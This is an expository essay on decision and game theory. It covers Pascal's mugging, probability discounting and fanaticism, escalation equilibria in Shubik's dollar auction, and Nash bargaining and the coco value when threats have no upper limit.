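Monton argues that life is too short for gains and losses to average out when probabilities are tiny, which undermines the common defence of expected value as a good long-run policy. If one mugger in every 10¹⁶ were honest, and a new mugger stopped Pascal every second, he would wait more than 300 million years on average for one who kept his promise. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that, when people consider the larger series to which a moral decision belongs, all but the most risk-averse would prefer to maximise expected value throughout. That is a good argument for a doctor who makes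 thousands of decisions, but Pascal would almost certainly never see a reward, even if he were mugged all his life.

Wilkinson accepts that Monton's argument has some force when people are choosing for their own benefit. He thinks it is weaker in ethics, because how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and improbable gambles may succeed if enough people take them. Pascal wants happy days only for himself, so Monton's argument fits his case well.

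### How small is a small chance?

Under the simplest version of discounting, what Pascal ignores depends on how finely he divides the outcomes. Suppose the devil offers ten happy years with a probability of one half. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. If Pascal treats each way as a separate outcome, he ignores all of them.

Beckstead and Thomas fix this with "tail discounting". With a threshold of one in a billion, Pascal would set aside only results so good that his chance of doing at least that well is below the threshold, and results so bad that his chance of doing at least that badly is below it. He would compare his options by the expected value of what remains, and use the extremes only to break ties. He can then count the ten happy years and still ignore the mugger.

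Dividing a risk over time causes more trouble. Isaacs (2016) replied to Smith that nobody can rationally neglect probabilities, and repeated risks show why it is dangerous to try. Suppose Pascal ignores any chance below one in a million, and a stranger gives him a small treat each time he takes a one-in-ten-million risk of death. He accepts every time, since each risk is too small to count. After ten million treats, the chance that he would have died is

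1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^10,000,000 ≈ 0.63

So anyone who knows his threshold can get him to run a large risk by dividing it into small ones.

Pascal would refuse if someone offered him the whole series at once. He could therefore make it a rule to judge each risk as part of a series. But he would have to decide which series it belongs to, and the stranger needn't tell him how many offers are coming. He can ignore far fewer risks if the series includes everything he will ever do, and fewer still if it also includes everyone else's choices.

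Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise way of deciding which small probabilities to ignore, including tail discounting, leads either to verdicts about as fanatical as the original ones or to circular preferences. Letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't avoid the dilemma. Someone with circular preferences is in the same position as the man who pays to get his first ticket back and then trades it away again.

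The threshold also produces odd choices. Tail discounting never ranks 10⁸⁰ lives at a probability just below the threshold above a single life at a probability just above it, even if the two probabilities differ by a trillionth of a percent. Above the threshold, Pascal is as fanatical as before. If the threshold is one in 100,000, he would give up any sure good for a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of some finite prize. The mugger therefore gains nothing by naming a larger number while Pascal's credence is below the threshold, but he has a strong incentive to look for slightly better evidence. Once that evidence raises Pascal's credence above the threshold, the mugger can get anything from him by promising a large enough prize.

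If Pascal ignores chances below a threshold, he also ignores differences that matter. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that people who exclude unlikely states are indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a small risk of a bad outcome and the same risk of a far worse one. If Pascal's threshold is one in a million, he doesn't mind whether his chance of being killed is one in two million or one in two billion. Using the ignored chances to break ties gives the right answer when the options are otherwise equal, but he would still take the larger risk to gain a penny.

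### The case for paying

Wilkinson thinks it is better to accept fanaticism than to live with these consequences. He compares two ways to spend $2,000. One is to buy bednets that will certainly save a person from malaria. The other is to fund research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a minuscule chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the far future. He holds that the research is the better choice, however small the chance, and that it would also be better if the number of lives were finite but large enough.

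He distrusts the intuition that this is absurd, because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one study, many respondents considered an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, people were unwilling to pay anything to insure against a 1 per cent chance of catastrophic loss. This is a fair reason for suspicion, but people who underrate a chance of one in 100 may not underrate one in 10¹⁶.

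Wilkinson defends fanaticism without relying on expected value, which his opponents already reject. One of his arguments is that multiplying every payoff by the same number shouldn't change which option is better. The donor with a limit on utility violates this principle. She prefers saving a million lives for sure to a 0.3 chance of saving ten million, but if we divide the payoffs by a million, she prefers a 0.3 chance of saving ten lives to saving one for sure. Someone can follow the principle and still reject fanaticism, but only with a sharp threshold like the one in tail discounting, where a tiny difference in probability outweighs any difference in value.

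His strongest arguments use a principle called stochastic dominance, which most decision theories accept. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Suppose one gamble gives 2 with probability 1/3, 1 with probability 1/3 and otherwise nothing. It dominates a 1/2 chance of 1 because it has a 2/3 chance of reaching at least 1 and a 1/3 chance of reaching 2.

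A one-in-a-billion chance of saving a vast number of lives doesn't dominate saving one life for sure, since it will almost certainly save nobody. But it can dominate if we also count the value of everything that ever happened in ancient Egypt, which our choice can't affect and which we are very unsure about. Saving one more life hardly changes the chance that the total reaches any particular level, while a one-in-a-billion chance of an enormous addition can raise that chance by more at every level. Wilkinson illustrates this with a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but has much heavier tails. In this example, the long shot dominates if the value of the past is so uncertain that it has only an even chance of lying within a billion lives of its central value.

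People who reject fanaticism must therefore sometimes change their preference because they are uncertain about ancient history. Wilkinson adds that they could remove the uncertainty by spending years studying the Bronze Age civilisation of the Indus Valley. If they think that a known past should make no difference, they can predict that, whatever they find, they will conclude that the long shot is no better than the sure thing. Yet they must prefer the long shot until they have done the research, which Wilkinson considers deeply irrational.

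### Stochastic dominance in the alley

Christian Tarsney proposes stochastic dominance as a general decision theory. Under this theory, people must not choose an option that another one dominates, but they don't have to maximise the expectation of any particular utility function. He argues that our uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is already wide enough to require taking many long shots, even those with probabilities of one in a billion and probably much lower.

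Unlike expected utility with no limit on utility, this theory can allow Pascal to keep his wallet however large the mugger's promise is. Suppose his credence in the promise is 10⁻¹⁶ and he cares only about his own happy days. Even an infinite reward can raise his chance of reaching any given number of days by at most 10⁻¹⁶. Losing the wallet lowers his chance of reaching some number by more than that, unless he was already uncertain about his future on a scale of around 10¹⁶ days. So neither paying nor refusing dominates the other, and he may do either.

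A Pascal who cares about all the happy days in the universe is less safe. His uncertainty about their total, which depends on astronomy, may well be great enough for a large promise to make paying the dominant choice, provided that his credence in the promise doesn't fall as the promise grows.

### Trouble for the fanatics

The arguments from distant events seem less decisive when applied to fanatics. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) shows that the principle that adding the same distant prospect to two options never changes which is better conflicts with stochastic dominance.

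His proof uses three lotteries over the number of happy lives. Lottery W is the St Petersburg game with lives as prizes instead of dollars. The other two also depend on a bonus coin. Lottery X creates one life if the bonus coin lands heads, and twice as many lives as W, minus one, if it lands tails. Lottery Y does the same with heads and tails reversed.

X therefore has a 1/2 chance of one life, a 1/4 chance of three and a 1/8 chance of seven, while W has the same chances of two, four and eight. So W dominates X, and it dominates Y for the same reason. Now suppose one lottery takes place here and another in a distant galaxy. If distant prospects make no difference, W in both places must be better than X here and Y there. But however the coins land, one of X and Y creates a single life and the other creates one fewer than twice as many as W. Together they create as many lives as two copies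 of W, so neither combination can be better.

Wilkinson's Indus Valley example relies on the principle that we should already make any judgement we know we would make after learning more. Russell finds the same problem with this principle. Pascal's two St Petersburg tickets are a counterexample, because he knows he will prefer the unplayed ticket once he sees what the other has won, but he doesn't prefer it now. Restricted versions of both principles can still support fanaticism with stronger assumptions. Russell doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true, and he finds all the consistent views very strange.

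The most serious difficulty for a fanatic in Pascal's position is infinite reward. For any sure good and any credence p above zero, there is some finite number of happy days such that he prefers a chance p of getting them to the sure good. Living happily for ever is better still, so he must also prefer a chance p of that. The mugger can therefore promise eternal happiness instead of ever larger numbers of days. The fanatic's one remaining defence was to lower his credence as the promises grew, but this fails here because any credence above zero is enough.

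Beckstead and Thomas imagine a whole civilisation in this position. Our descendants are almost certain that an infinite good is impossible, and they are right. They can use their resources either to build a finite utopia or to keep looking for infinite value. If they are fanatics, they will probably devote nearly everything to the search and continue for as long as they aren't completely sure it is hopeless.

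### A pint for the future of humanity

All the muggers so far have relied on magic or made up their numbers. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* instead uses numbers from research on existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that destroys humanity or its potential. In a modern pub, the mugger shows a descendant of Pascal published estimates that the Earth will stay habitable for about a billion years and that around ten quadrillion people could live in that time. He says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. He adds that the brewery that made Pascal's beer also develops vaccines and needs another £2 for its electricity bill to finish one in time, so Pascal should buy him a pint.

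Pascal gives the plague a credence of one in a billion and, if the plague is real, gives the rest of the story one in a million. Together that makes one in a quadrillion. With ten quadrillion lives at stake, the expected benefit of the pint is

10¹⁶ × 10⁻¹⁵ = 10 lives

Pascal objects that humanity will probably die out early, and he puts the chance at 99 per cent. Counting only the remaining 1 per cent leaves an expected gain of a tenth of a life. At 20,000 days to a life, that is 2,000 days (the dialogue gives 200), which is still enough for him to buy the pint.

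He can't accuse this mugger of picking a number to suit the argument, because he checked the estimates himself. The leverage penalty doesn't help much either. A limit of 100/n would allow a credence of up to 10⁻¹⁴ in a chance to save 10¹⁶ people, and his credence is already ten times lower than that. He could reasonably say that one in a quadrillion is far too high for a claim made by a stranger who wants a drink, but the mugger has another argument that doesn't require anyone to believe him.

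The mugger says that every action has some tiny chance of causing or preventing human extinction. If Pascal drives to one shop, he might crash into an envoy who is about to secure a peace treaty. Pascal answers that the other shop has bright orange packaging, which might make some future leader irritable and rash. He suggests that such possibilities roughly cancel, but the mugger replies that, with ten quadrillion lives at stake, the slightest difference in probability outweighs the price of groceries. Pascal can then be swayed without anyone threatening him, whenever he thinks of another way the world might end.

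With a limit on utility, Pascal would not have to pay the price of the pint. If no outcome can be worth more than ten billion lives, a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of any outcome is worth at most a hundred-thousandth of a life. Wilkinson cites a 2019 GiveWell estimate that about $3,710 given to the Against Malaria Foundation prevents the death of one young child. At that rate, the chance would be worth at most about four cents. But Pascal would then have to count the loss of all future generations as no worse than the loss of ten billion people, which is not many more than are alive today.

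He could also ignore any chance as small as one in a quadrillion, which would let him stop worrying about shops. This policy works for one man in a pub, but less well if everyone follows it. Suppose a billion people could each pay £2 to reduce the risk of extinction by one in a quadrillion, and the reductions added up. If they all ignored their own contribution, they would keep £2 billion and give up a one-in-a-million chance of saving humanity.

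## What happens when two rivals can always outbid each other?

The two strangers in the alley can keep topping each other because they only have to name a larger number. Rivals who spend money or build weapons have to pay for every increase. The best-known model of such a contest is the dollar auction, which the economist Martin Shubik presented in *The Dollar Auction game* (1971). An auctioneer offers a dollar bill and takes bids in steps of 5 cents. The highest bidder pays her bid and gets the dollar. The second-highest bidder also pays his bid but gets nothing.

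### Why each raise looks worthwhile

Alice opens the bidding for a dollar at 5 cents, hoping to make 95. Bob bids 10 cents, hoping to make 90. Alice can now quit and lose 5 cents, or bid 15 cents and make 85 if Bob gives up, so she raises. The same reasoning takes the bids past a dollar. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) describes the point where one bidder has reached 95 cents and the other a dollar. The trailing bidder loses 95 cents if she quits, but only 5 if she bids $1.05 and wins. Her rival would then lose a dollar by quitting, but only 10 cents if he bids $1.10 and wins.

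Let b be the trailing bidder's last bid in cents, so that the leader has bid b + 5. If she quits, she ends up with −b. If she tops the leader, her bid becomes b + 10, and if he then gives up she ends up with

100 − (b + 10) = 90 − b

If he gives up, she is 90 cents better off than if she had quit. If he raises again and she quits then, she is 10 cents worse off. So one more raise is worth making whenever the chance that he gives up is above 10 per cent, whether the bidding has reached 5 cents or $50. Her earlier bids don't affect the comparison, because she has to pay them whatever she does next.

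Planning ahead doesn't necessarily help. Ødegaard and Zheng point out in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* (2017) that a bidder may decide at the start to drop out at some price, but when she gets there she can still retake the lead with one small raise. Shubik, who liked to run the auction at parties, wrote that the two bidders often paid a total of three to five dollars.

### Equal budgets

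O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, showed that two perfectly rational bidders with limited money would not bid against each other. He assumed that they have equal budgets, bid in multiples of five cents, and cannot make threats or collude. He also assumed that a bidder stays silent when bidding would lead to the same payoff. If each has $2.50, the first bidder should open with 60 cents and the other should stay out.

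Reasoning backwards from the largest possible bid shows why. In nickels, the dollar is worth 20 and each budget is 50. A bid of 50 wins because nobody can top it. Someone who is behind gains by jumping to 50 if the jump costs her less than 20, so she must already have bid at least 31.

A bid of 31 is therefore as good as a bid of 50 against a rival who has bid less than 31. He would have to spend at least 20 more to reach 50, and if he raises by less, she will jump to 50 herself. By the same argument, a bid of 12 is as good as a bid of 31, because someone who has bid at least 12 can reach 31 for less than 20 more. The opener can bid 12 nickels, or 60 cents, and keep a profit of 40 cents.

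If b is now each player's budget and s the value of the prize, both in bid units, the correct opening bid is

((b − 1) mod (s − 1)) + 1

where "mod" means the remainder after division. With b = 50 and s = 20, dividing 49 by 19 leaves 11, and adding 1 gives 12. *More Escalation* (2008), a textbook chapter, proves the result in full.

| Budget of each player | Budget in nickels | Opening bid | Opener's profit |
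|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 20 | 5 cents | 95 cents |
| $1.90 | 38 | 95 cents | 5 cents |
| $1.95 | 39 | 5 cents | 95 cents |
| $2.50 | 50 | 60 cents | 40 cents |
| $2.85 | 57 | 95 cents | 5 cents |
| $2.90 | 58 | 5 cents | 95 cents |
| $1,000,000 | 20,000,000 | 55 cents | 45 cents |

As the budgets grow, the opening bid climbs from 5 cents to 95, drops back to 5, and repeats this cycle with every 95 cents added. An extra nickel in the budgets changes the opening bid even when both players are millionaires, so we can't find the right opening for unlimited budgets by looking at larger and larger ones.

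O'Neill concludes that the auction exploits some irrationality in its players and is not innately a trap like the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. His conclusion follows from his assumptions, but they are demanding. If both players have $2.85 and the opener bids 60 cents by mistake, her rival takes the dollar for 95 cents and she loses her 60. If players did bid when they were indifferent, the steps would be 20 nickels long instead of 19, and the right opening with $2.50 would be 50 cents. With a million dollars each, the 55-cent opening works only if the rival foresees a chain of more than a million jumps, ending at the last nickel in her account.

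According to Ødegaard and Zheng, Wolfgang Leininger (1989) and Gabrielle Demange (1992) also gave the bidders a common budget, but each changed something else. In one version, Leininger dropped the minimum raise. Two bidders can then outbid each other forever without paying much. If the bidding opens at 5 cents and each raise is half the size of the last (2.5 cents, then 1.25, and so on), the bid never reaches 10 cents.

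Demange's *Rational Escalation* (1992) studies players who are unsure of each other's strength. It proves that the only stable equilibrium may then involve escalation, and interprets the bidding as a struggle to find out who is stronger. This seems closer to a real conflict than O'Neill's version, because governments rarely know their rival's exact limit. The result also means that a damaging fight doesn't prove that anyone was irrational.

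### Taking the budget away

O'Neill's cycle suggests that an upper limit on bids can produce something of general interest, although Shubik left one out because he thought it would not. An auction without a limit has no last possible bid from which to reason backwards, so it needs a different method.

In *Coalgebraic Analysis of Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Infinite Games without Discounting*, Abramsky and Winschel (2012) reduce this bidding contest to a game in which Alice and Bob take turns and can only stop or continue. Whoever stops in round n loses n, and the other player gets r − n, where r is the value of the prize. If both continue, round n + 1 begins. They prove that the game has exactly two subgame-perfect equilibria. In one, Alice always stops and Bob always continues, and in the other, the roles are reversed.

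Each plan is the best reply to the other. If Bob expects Alice to stop at her next turn, he gains by continuing, because one more raise costs 1 and wins him r. If Alice expects Bob to continue forever, she loses least by stopping now, since each further round adds to her loss. This remains true however high the bids have gone, so Bob would always have reason to carry out his threat to keep raising. That makes his threat credible, unlike the established firm's threat to fight a newcomer.

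No other pair of plans is an equilibrium. If both players plan to stop at some of their turns, then at some turn one of them stops even though the other would have stopped next, so she should have continued. If Bob always continues and Alice continues for a while before stopping, she should have stopped sooner. If both always continue from some point on, the game never ends and neither player gets a payoff, which the definition of equilibrium rules out.

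If both players refuse to bid at every turn, they aren't in equilibrium, because when Alice is certain to stop, Bob can take the dollar by making one more bid. Lescanne and Perrinel (2010), in *On the Rationality of Escalation*, admit that they thought this was an equilibrium until they tried and failed to prove it with Coq, a program that checks proofs.

In *Rationality and Escalation in Infinite Extensive Games*, Lescanne (2011) blames this kind of error on cutting the game off at a finite point and assuming that the result holds for the endless one. He compares it to the mistake of assuming that an infinite sum of smooth waves must be smooth. Karl Weierstrass found such a sum that is nowhere smooth, although every finite part of it is. The comparison is fair, and O'Neill's opening bids, which never approach a limit, are another example of the problem.

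Alice and Bob can't work out from the two equilibria which of them should give way. The equilibria are mirror images, apart from who moves first, and neither player's costs or resources favour one equilibrium over the other. If each player expects the other to give way, both continue.

### Is endless escalation rational?

Lescanne and Perrinel argue that Alice and Bob could go on like this forever without either making an irrational choice. They count a choice as rational if it belongs to some subgame-perfect equilibrium. In the middle of the auction, Alice can rationally stop because Bob might continue forever, or rationally continue because Bob might stop at every turn from then on. Bob can reason the same way. If both keep choosing to continue, the bids rise without end, even though every choice was part of an equilibrium. Lescanne also applies the argument to speculative bubbles, and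 says that this behaviour follows logically from the assumption that resources are infinite.

Abramsky and Winschel reply that once both players have continued for one round, they both know they aren't in an equilibrium, because in either equilibrium one player stops at the first opportunity. What the players should do next depends on what each believes about the other. The model leaves those beliefs out, so Abramsky and Winschel recommend one that represents them explicitly.

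Lescanne and Perrinel could answer that after any round, the rest of the auction is another auction of the same kind, with the same two equilibria. Alice may suppose that Bob has been stubborn so far but will now give up. This is consistent once or twice. But if she has been wrong about it a thousand times, she needs some reason to believe it again, and the rule that every choice must belong to some equilibrium doesn't give her one. The rule lets her switch at each turn to whichever theory of Bob makes raising worthwhile.

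Their treatment of endless play also makes it look better than it is. They assign no payoff to a game that never ends, arguing that a player who works like a computer could not calculate one. Alice then can't compare playing forever with stopping. If we count what she pays, as Ødegaard and Zheng do, her total payment grows without limit, so playing forever is worse than stopping at any point.

Lescanne later softened the claim in *Intelligent escalation and the principle of relativity* (2015). He borrows a distinction from psychology between the algorithmic mind, which he equates with intelligence, and full rationality, which also needs a reflective mind. He now calls players who escalate intelligent but not fully rational, and adds that a player and an outside observer will judge the player's choices differently. The revised claim is easier to accept but much less surprising.

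### Quitting at random

In both equilibria so far, each player follows a fixed plan. In another, both players decide partly by chance whether to quit. The simplest case is a variant that Lescanne and Perrinel mention, in which bidders put money in a hat and never get it back, and the last to add money wins the prize. Suppose each bid is a nickel and the prize is a dollar.

Alice will only quit at random if she is indifferent between quitting and raising. Quitting costs her nothing more, so her turn must be worth zero to her either way. If she raises, she pays 5 cents. Bob then quits with probability q, and she gets the dollar. Otherwise he raises and it is her turn again, which is worth zero. So

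q × 100 + (1 − q) × 0 − 5 = 0

and q is 5 per cent. The same calculation applies to Bob, so each of them quits with a probability of 5 per cent at every turn. In Shubik's auction the figure is 10 per cent, because a bidder who is 5 cents behind must add 10 cents to her bid to take the lead. Ødegaard and Zheng give the general rule as 2δ/v, where δ is the bid increment and v the value of the prize.

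The probability of another raise doesn't depend on how high the bids have gone, so a fight that has reached $10 is as likely to continue as one that has just begun. Every fight eventually ends, but the bidding can reach any price before it does. If Alice has opened with 5 cents in Shubik's auction, there will be nine further raises on average, and the two bidders will pay an average of 95 cents in total. The winning bid will be more than a dollar in about 12 per cent of auctions, and the total paid will be between three and five dollars in about 4 per cent.

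The economist Martin Osborne, quoted in Lescanne's *Intelligent Escalation and Relativity* (2014), thought that payments of three to five dollars were obviously inconsistent with a subgame-perfect equilibrium, since everyone has the option of not bidding. That option limits the average payment, but bidders can still occasionally pay that much. Nobody would enter an auction in which she expected to lose money, so the bidders can't expect to pay more than a dollar between them. Ødegaard and Zheng prove that this limit holds in every equilibrium, although Shubik had conjectured that the auctioneer would make a profit. If auctioneers repeatedly make a profit, equilibrium play can't explain it.

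Random quitting also weakens Abramsky and Winschel's reply to Lescanne, because their theorem covers only fixed plans. Two players who have both raised ten times may still be in the equilibrium with random quitting, where a long run of raises is unlikely but possible. However, this equilibrium doesn't support the claim that they could rationally go on forever, because the probability that they do is zero.

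In equilibrium, Alice is indifferent between raising and quitting, so her only reason to quit with a probability of exactly 10 per cent is that it keeps Bob indifferent too. A small change in her estimate of Bob's chance of quitting ends her indifference. She should raise every time if she thinks it is always 11 per cent, and quit at once if she thinks it is always 9 per cent.

### Three or more bidders

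A third bidder can sit out while the others bid against each other, then rejoin later. Ødegaard and Zheng analyse this case under rules in which everyone, not just the top two, pays their own highest bid. In each round, everyone except the leader decides whether to bid, and if several want to, one of them is chosen at random.

Fights between only two players remain possible, but in one equilibrium there is no fight. Someone bids 5 cents and wins the dollar, because the others expect that a challenge would start a duel with random quitting. The challenger's expected winnings in that duel would exactly cover the 10 cents he had to spend to enter, so he is indifferent between challenging and staying out. With three players, there is an equilibrium for every probability of challenging from zero to about 78 per cent, and the auctioneer's average takings range from 5 cents to a dollar. Ødegaard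 and Zheng suggest that the escalation people observe may be a failure to coordinate on one of the cheaper equilibria. This may explain why bidders fight, but even the most expensive of these equilibria costs them no more than a dollar on average.

In *Trilateral escalation in the dollar auction* (2022), Ødegaard and Zheng describe equilibria in which all three players keep competing. The last-place player keeps trying to take the lead until he falls a certain distance behind. One step before that point, the second-place player holds back so that he can take it.

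Suppose that players give up once they are 20 cents behind the leader. Alice leads with 15 cents, Bob has bid 10 and Carol 5. Bob and Carol both want to bid 20 cents, and one of them is chosen at random. If it is Carol, she leads, Alice is second and Bob is third, 10 cents behind, so the situation repeats with the roles changed. If it is Bob, he leads with 20 cents, Alice has 15 and Carol has 5. Alice now holds back, because if she bid 25 cents, Carol would be 20 cents behind and would drop out, leaving Alice in a duel worth no more than her raise had cost. If Carol bids 25 cents instead, Alice falls to third place but can still hope to gain. Ødegaard and Zheng's conditions imply that Carol bids with a probability of about 22 per cent. If she doesn't, Bob wins the dollar for 20 cents.

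They prove that, once the top two have emerged, such a three-way contest is better for each of the three players than a duel between two of them. In the example, when Alice, Bob and Carol stand at 15, 10 and 5 cents, their expected further gains total about 62 cents. If Carol dropped out for good, Alice could expect 10 cents and the others nothing. Adding a rival therefore makes the fight less wasteful. This result depends on all three players expecting the same pattern of play, and the three-player auction still has the two-way equilibria.

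### When raising is free

All these results depend on the cost of a raise. In the version with the hat, the probability of quitting is the cost of a raise divided by the value of the prize, so it shrinks as raises get cheaper and would be zero if they were free. At 5 cents a raise, the players quit 5 per cent of the time. At a hundredth of a cent, they quit 0.01 per cent of the time and make about 10,000 raises on average, though they still spend about a dollar in total.

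Lescanne studies a game of this kind, the 0,1 game, in which whoever stops first gets 0 and the other player gets 1, however long the game lasts. According to *The risk of divergence* (2015), there is an equilibrium whenever one player always continues and the other, no matter how many turns have passed, would still stop at some later turn. She can stop at her first turn or her thousandth, since she gets 0 either way. Abramsky and Winschel's reply therefore fails here, because a thousand rounds in which both continue are compatible with equilibrium, and neither player learns from them that something has gone wrong. Lescanne remarks that a player in this game has no clue which strategy her opponent is following.

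Like the players of the 0,1 game, and unlike the bidders for the dollar, the strangers in the alley lose nothing by continuing. Pascal therefore can't count on them to stop eventually, whereas bidders who quit at random must.

A fee for speaking would shorten the contest. If Pascal's decision were worth 10 livres to each stranger and every new claim cost them 1 livre, they could play as in the version with the hat, each quitting with a probability of 10 per cent at every turn. But a flat fee would not limit the size of their claims, because a stranger can threaten 3^^^^3 people in a single sentence. In the dollar auction, a bidder who raises her bid by a million dollars must pay a million dollars more. To limit the strangers' claims in the same way, the fee would have to grow with the number of people threatened.

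## What is a threat worth in bargaining if it has no upper limit?

Bidders in the dollar auction have to pay for every raise. In bargaining, someone can improve her terms by making a larger threat, and she loses nothing by it as long as the two sides agree. The mathematician John Nash worked out how much her terms improve.

### Splitting the gains

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, begins with a case without threats. Two people can make any of several deals, and neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. If they don't agree, they end up at a fixed disagreement point, which Nash sets at zero for both. He assumes they are rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences.

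He then lists conditions for a fair bargain. No other available deal should be better for both people than the one they choose. If their positions are symmetrical, they should gain equally. If they would choose a deal from a large set, they should still choose it when some of the other deals are no longer available. The units in which we measure each person's utility shouldn't matter. The only rule that meets all these conditions is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two gains.

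To see why, rescale the utilities so that the deal with the largest product gives each person a gain of 1. No available deal can then give them more than 2 in total. If one did, some lottery between it and the first deal would have a product above 1. All the available deals therefore fit inside a square that is symmetric between the two people and has one side along the line where the gains add up to 2. If every point in the square were available, symmetry would require a gain of 1 each. Removing the unavailable points shouldn't change that.

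In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap belongings without money. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. By the values Nash assigns, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. If they can also pay each other, and each unit of utility is worth a dollar, their total gain is largest when each object goes to whoever values it more. That total is $18. Bill can give Jack the book and $9 for the pen, the toy and the knife, so that each gains $9.

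When people can pay each other like this, payoffs are transferable, and Nash's rule divides the gains equally. Let T be the largest total that Ann and Ben can reach together, and let a and b be what they get if they fail to agree. Then

Ann's share = a + (T − a − b) / 2 = T/2 + (a − b)/2

Ben's share = T/2 − (a − b)/2

Two people are dividing $100, and she can break his $50 window if the talks fail. Failure would leave her with a = 0 and him with b = −50. With these values, they agree on $75 for her and $25 for him, and the window stays intact.

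### Choosing what to threaten

In Nash's 1953 theory, each side first picks a threat that it must carry out if they fail to agree. The two sides then bargain, and their threats determine the disagreement point, which is the outcome if both threats are carried out. Nash assumes that the threats are binding, so the theory leaves open whether a real threatener would follow through.

In a 1950 paper for the RAND Corporation, Nash described two ways of reaching the solution. One uses axioms, and the other models the negotiation as a game. In a simple version of such a game, each person makes a demand and gets it if the two demands are compatible. But any two demands that exactly use up the total form an equilibrium, provided each person gets at least as much as at the disagreement point, so selecting one equilibrium requires a further reason. Nash suggested a reason but did not pursue it, and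 Abreu and Pearce later formalised it.

Since only the difference a − b affects the shares, Ann picks the threat that makes it as large as possible and Ben picks the one that makes it as small as possible. Each gains what the other loses, so this is a zero-sum game. If V is its value, Ann gets T/2 + V/2 and Ben gets T/2 − V/2. A threat is therefore worth half the difference between the harm it would do to the other side and the harm it would do to the side making it.

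Suppose Ann and Ben can earn 10 by working together and nothing otherwise. Ann can also harm Ben by D, at a cost of 1 to herself, while Ben has no way to harm Ann. If she makes the threat, the disagreement point is −1 for her and −D for him, so V = D − 1 and

Ann's share = 10/2 + (D − 1)/2 = (9 + D)/2

The threat is worth making whenever D is greater than 1.

| Harm Ann can do (D) | Ann's share | Ben's share |
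|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 11 | 10 | 0 |
| 100 | 54.5 | −44.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,004.5 | −499,994.5 |

Once D is above 11, Ben gives Ann everything they earn together and also pays her from his own money. He would be better off if he had never met her, but when D is 100, paying her 44.5 is still better than losing 100.

If there is no threat cap, meaning no largest harm that Ann can do, her share has no finite value. Whatever harm she threatens, raising it by 2 would raise her share by 1, so she has no best threat.

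A higher cost to Ann doesn't necessarily limit V. If she lost 99 cents for every dollar of harm, V would be 0.01 × D, which still grows without limit. Suppose instead that harming Ben by D cost her D²/100. Then V would be D − D²/100, which peaks at 25 when D is 50, and she would get 17.5. Unlimited power to harm Ben therefore gives Ann a limited share only if her own losses eventually keep pace with his.

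### The coco value

Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, point out that when two people have full information and transferable payoffs, all the major theories of bargaining with chosen threats give the same answer. They express it as the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value for short. If an outcome pays x to one player and y to the other, we can rewrite the payoffs as

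x = (x + y)/2 + (x − y)/2

y = (x + y)/2 + (y − x)/2

The first term is the same for both players, so they can treat that part as a team game and choose the outcome with the highest average payoff. In the second term, one player's gain is the other's loss, so that part is a zero-sum game. A player's coco value is the sum of what they get from the two parts.

Kalai and Kalai illustrate this with two hot-dog sellers who must each choose between an airport with 40 customers and a beach with 100. If they choose the same place, they split its customers equally. The first seller earns $1 per hot dog and the second earns $2. Together they earn the most, $240, when the first goes to the airport and the second to the beach, so the team part gives each $120. In the competitive part, both go to the beach, where the second seller earns $50 more than the first. Half of that difference, $25, moves from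 the first seller's share to the second's, leaving them with $95 and $145. In practice, the first seller goes to the airport, earns $40 and receives another $55 from the second.

The threat in this example is ordinary competition, and the formula applies equally to the power to burn down a rival's stall. Kalai and Kalai defend it by proving that the coco value is the only one that satisfies six conditions:

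- The players reach the largest possible total.
- Adding a fixed amount to one player's payoffs adds the same amount to her value.
- A player who always gets more than the other has at least as high a value.
- An action that merely duplicates a mixture of other actions makes no difference.
- Having more actions never hurts a player.
- Having more information never hurts her either.

When both players are fully informed, the proof is roughly as follows. Shift the payoffs so that the coco value is zero for both players. Give Ben an extra action that pays both of them zero, which can't hurt him and leaves the largest total at zero. Then remove all of Ann's options except her best strategy in the competitive part. Whatever Ben does, her average payoff is at least as high as his, so her value must be at least as high as his. Since the total is zero, she gets at least zero, and restoring her other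 actions can't hurt her. The same argument applies to Ben, so both must get exactly zero.

The condition that more actions never hurt a player also rules out a finite share for Ann when her threats have no cap. With a cap of D, she would get (9 + D)/2. Without a cap, she must get at least that much for every D, and (9 + D)/2 grows without limit as D increases.

### When neither side has a cap

Now suppose that Ann and Ben can each harm the other without limit and without losing anything themselves. The calculation below uses only the formula from Nash and the Kalais, but it is not theirs, because their assumptions exclude this case.

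Let x be the harm Ann threatens and y the harm Ben threatens. If they fail to agree, she gets −y and he gets −x, so the zero-sum game is over the difference x − y. Such a game has a lower value, the most that Ann can guarantee, and an upper value, the least to which Ben can hold her. When both players have finitely many actions and may randomise, the two are equal, and that common number is the value V in Nash's formula. Here, whatever x Ann chooses, Ben can choose a y that makes the difference as negative as he likes. Whatever y he chooses, she can make it as large as she likes. So

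lower value = sup_x inf_y (x − y) = −∞

upper value = inf_y sup_x (x − y) = +∞

Here, sup and inf are the upper and lower limits of what a player can achieve by varying x or y. Neither V nor the solution exists, even though Ann and Ben still have an ordinary surplus of 10 to divide.

Randomising doesn't help. If Ann chooses her threat by a lottery with a finite average, Ben can threaten more than that average. If she uses a lottery with an infinite average, like the St Petersburg game, Ben can use one too, and the expected difference is then infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Finitely additive strategies give Wald's game an equilibrium, but they don't guarantee one here, because the theorem used to prove that covers only games with bounded utilities.

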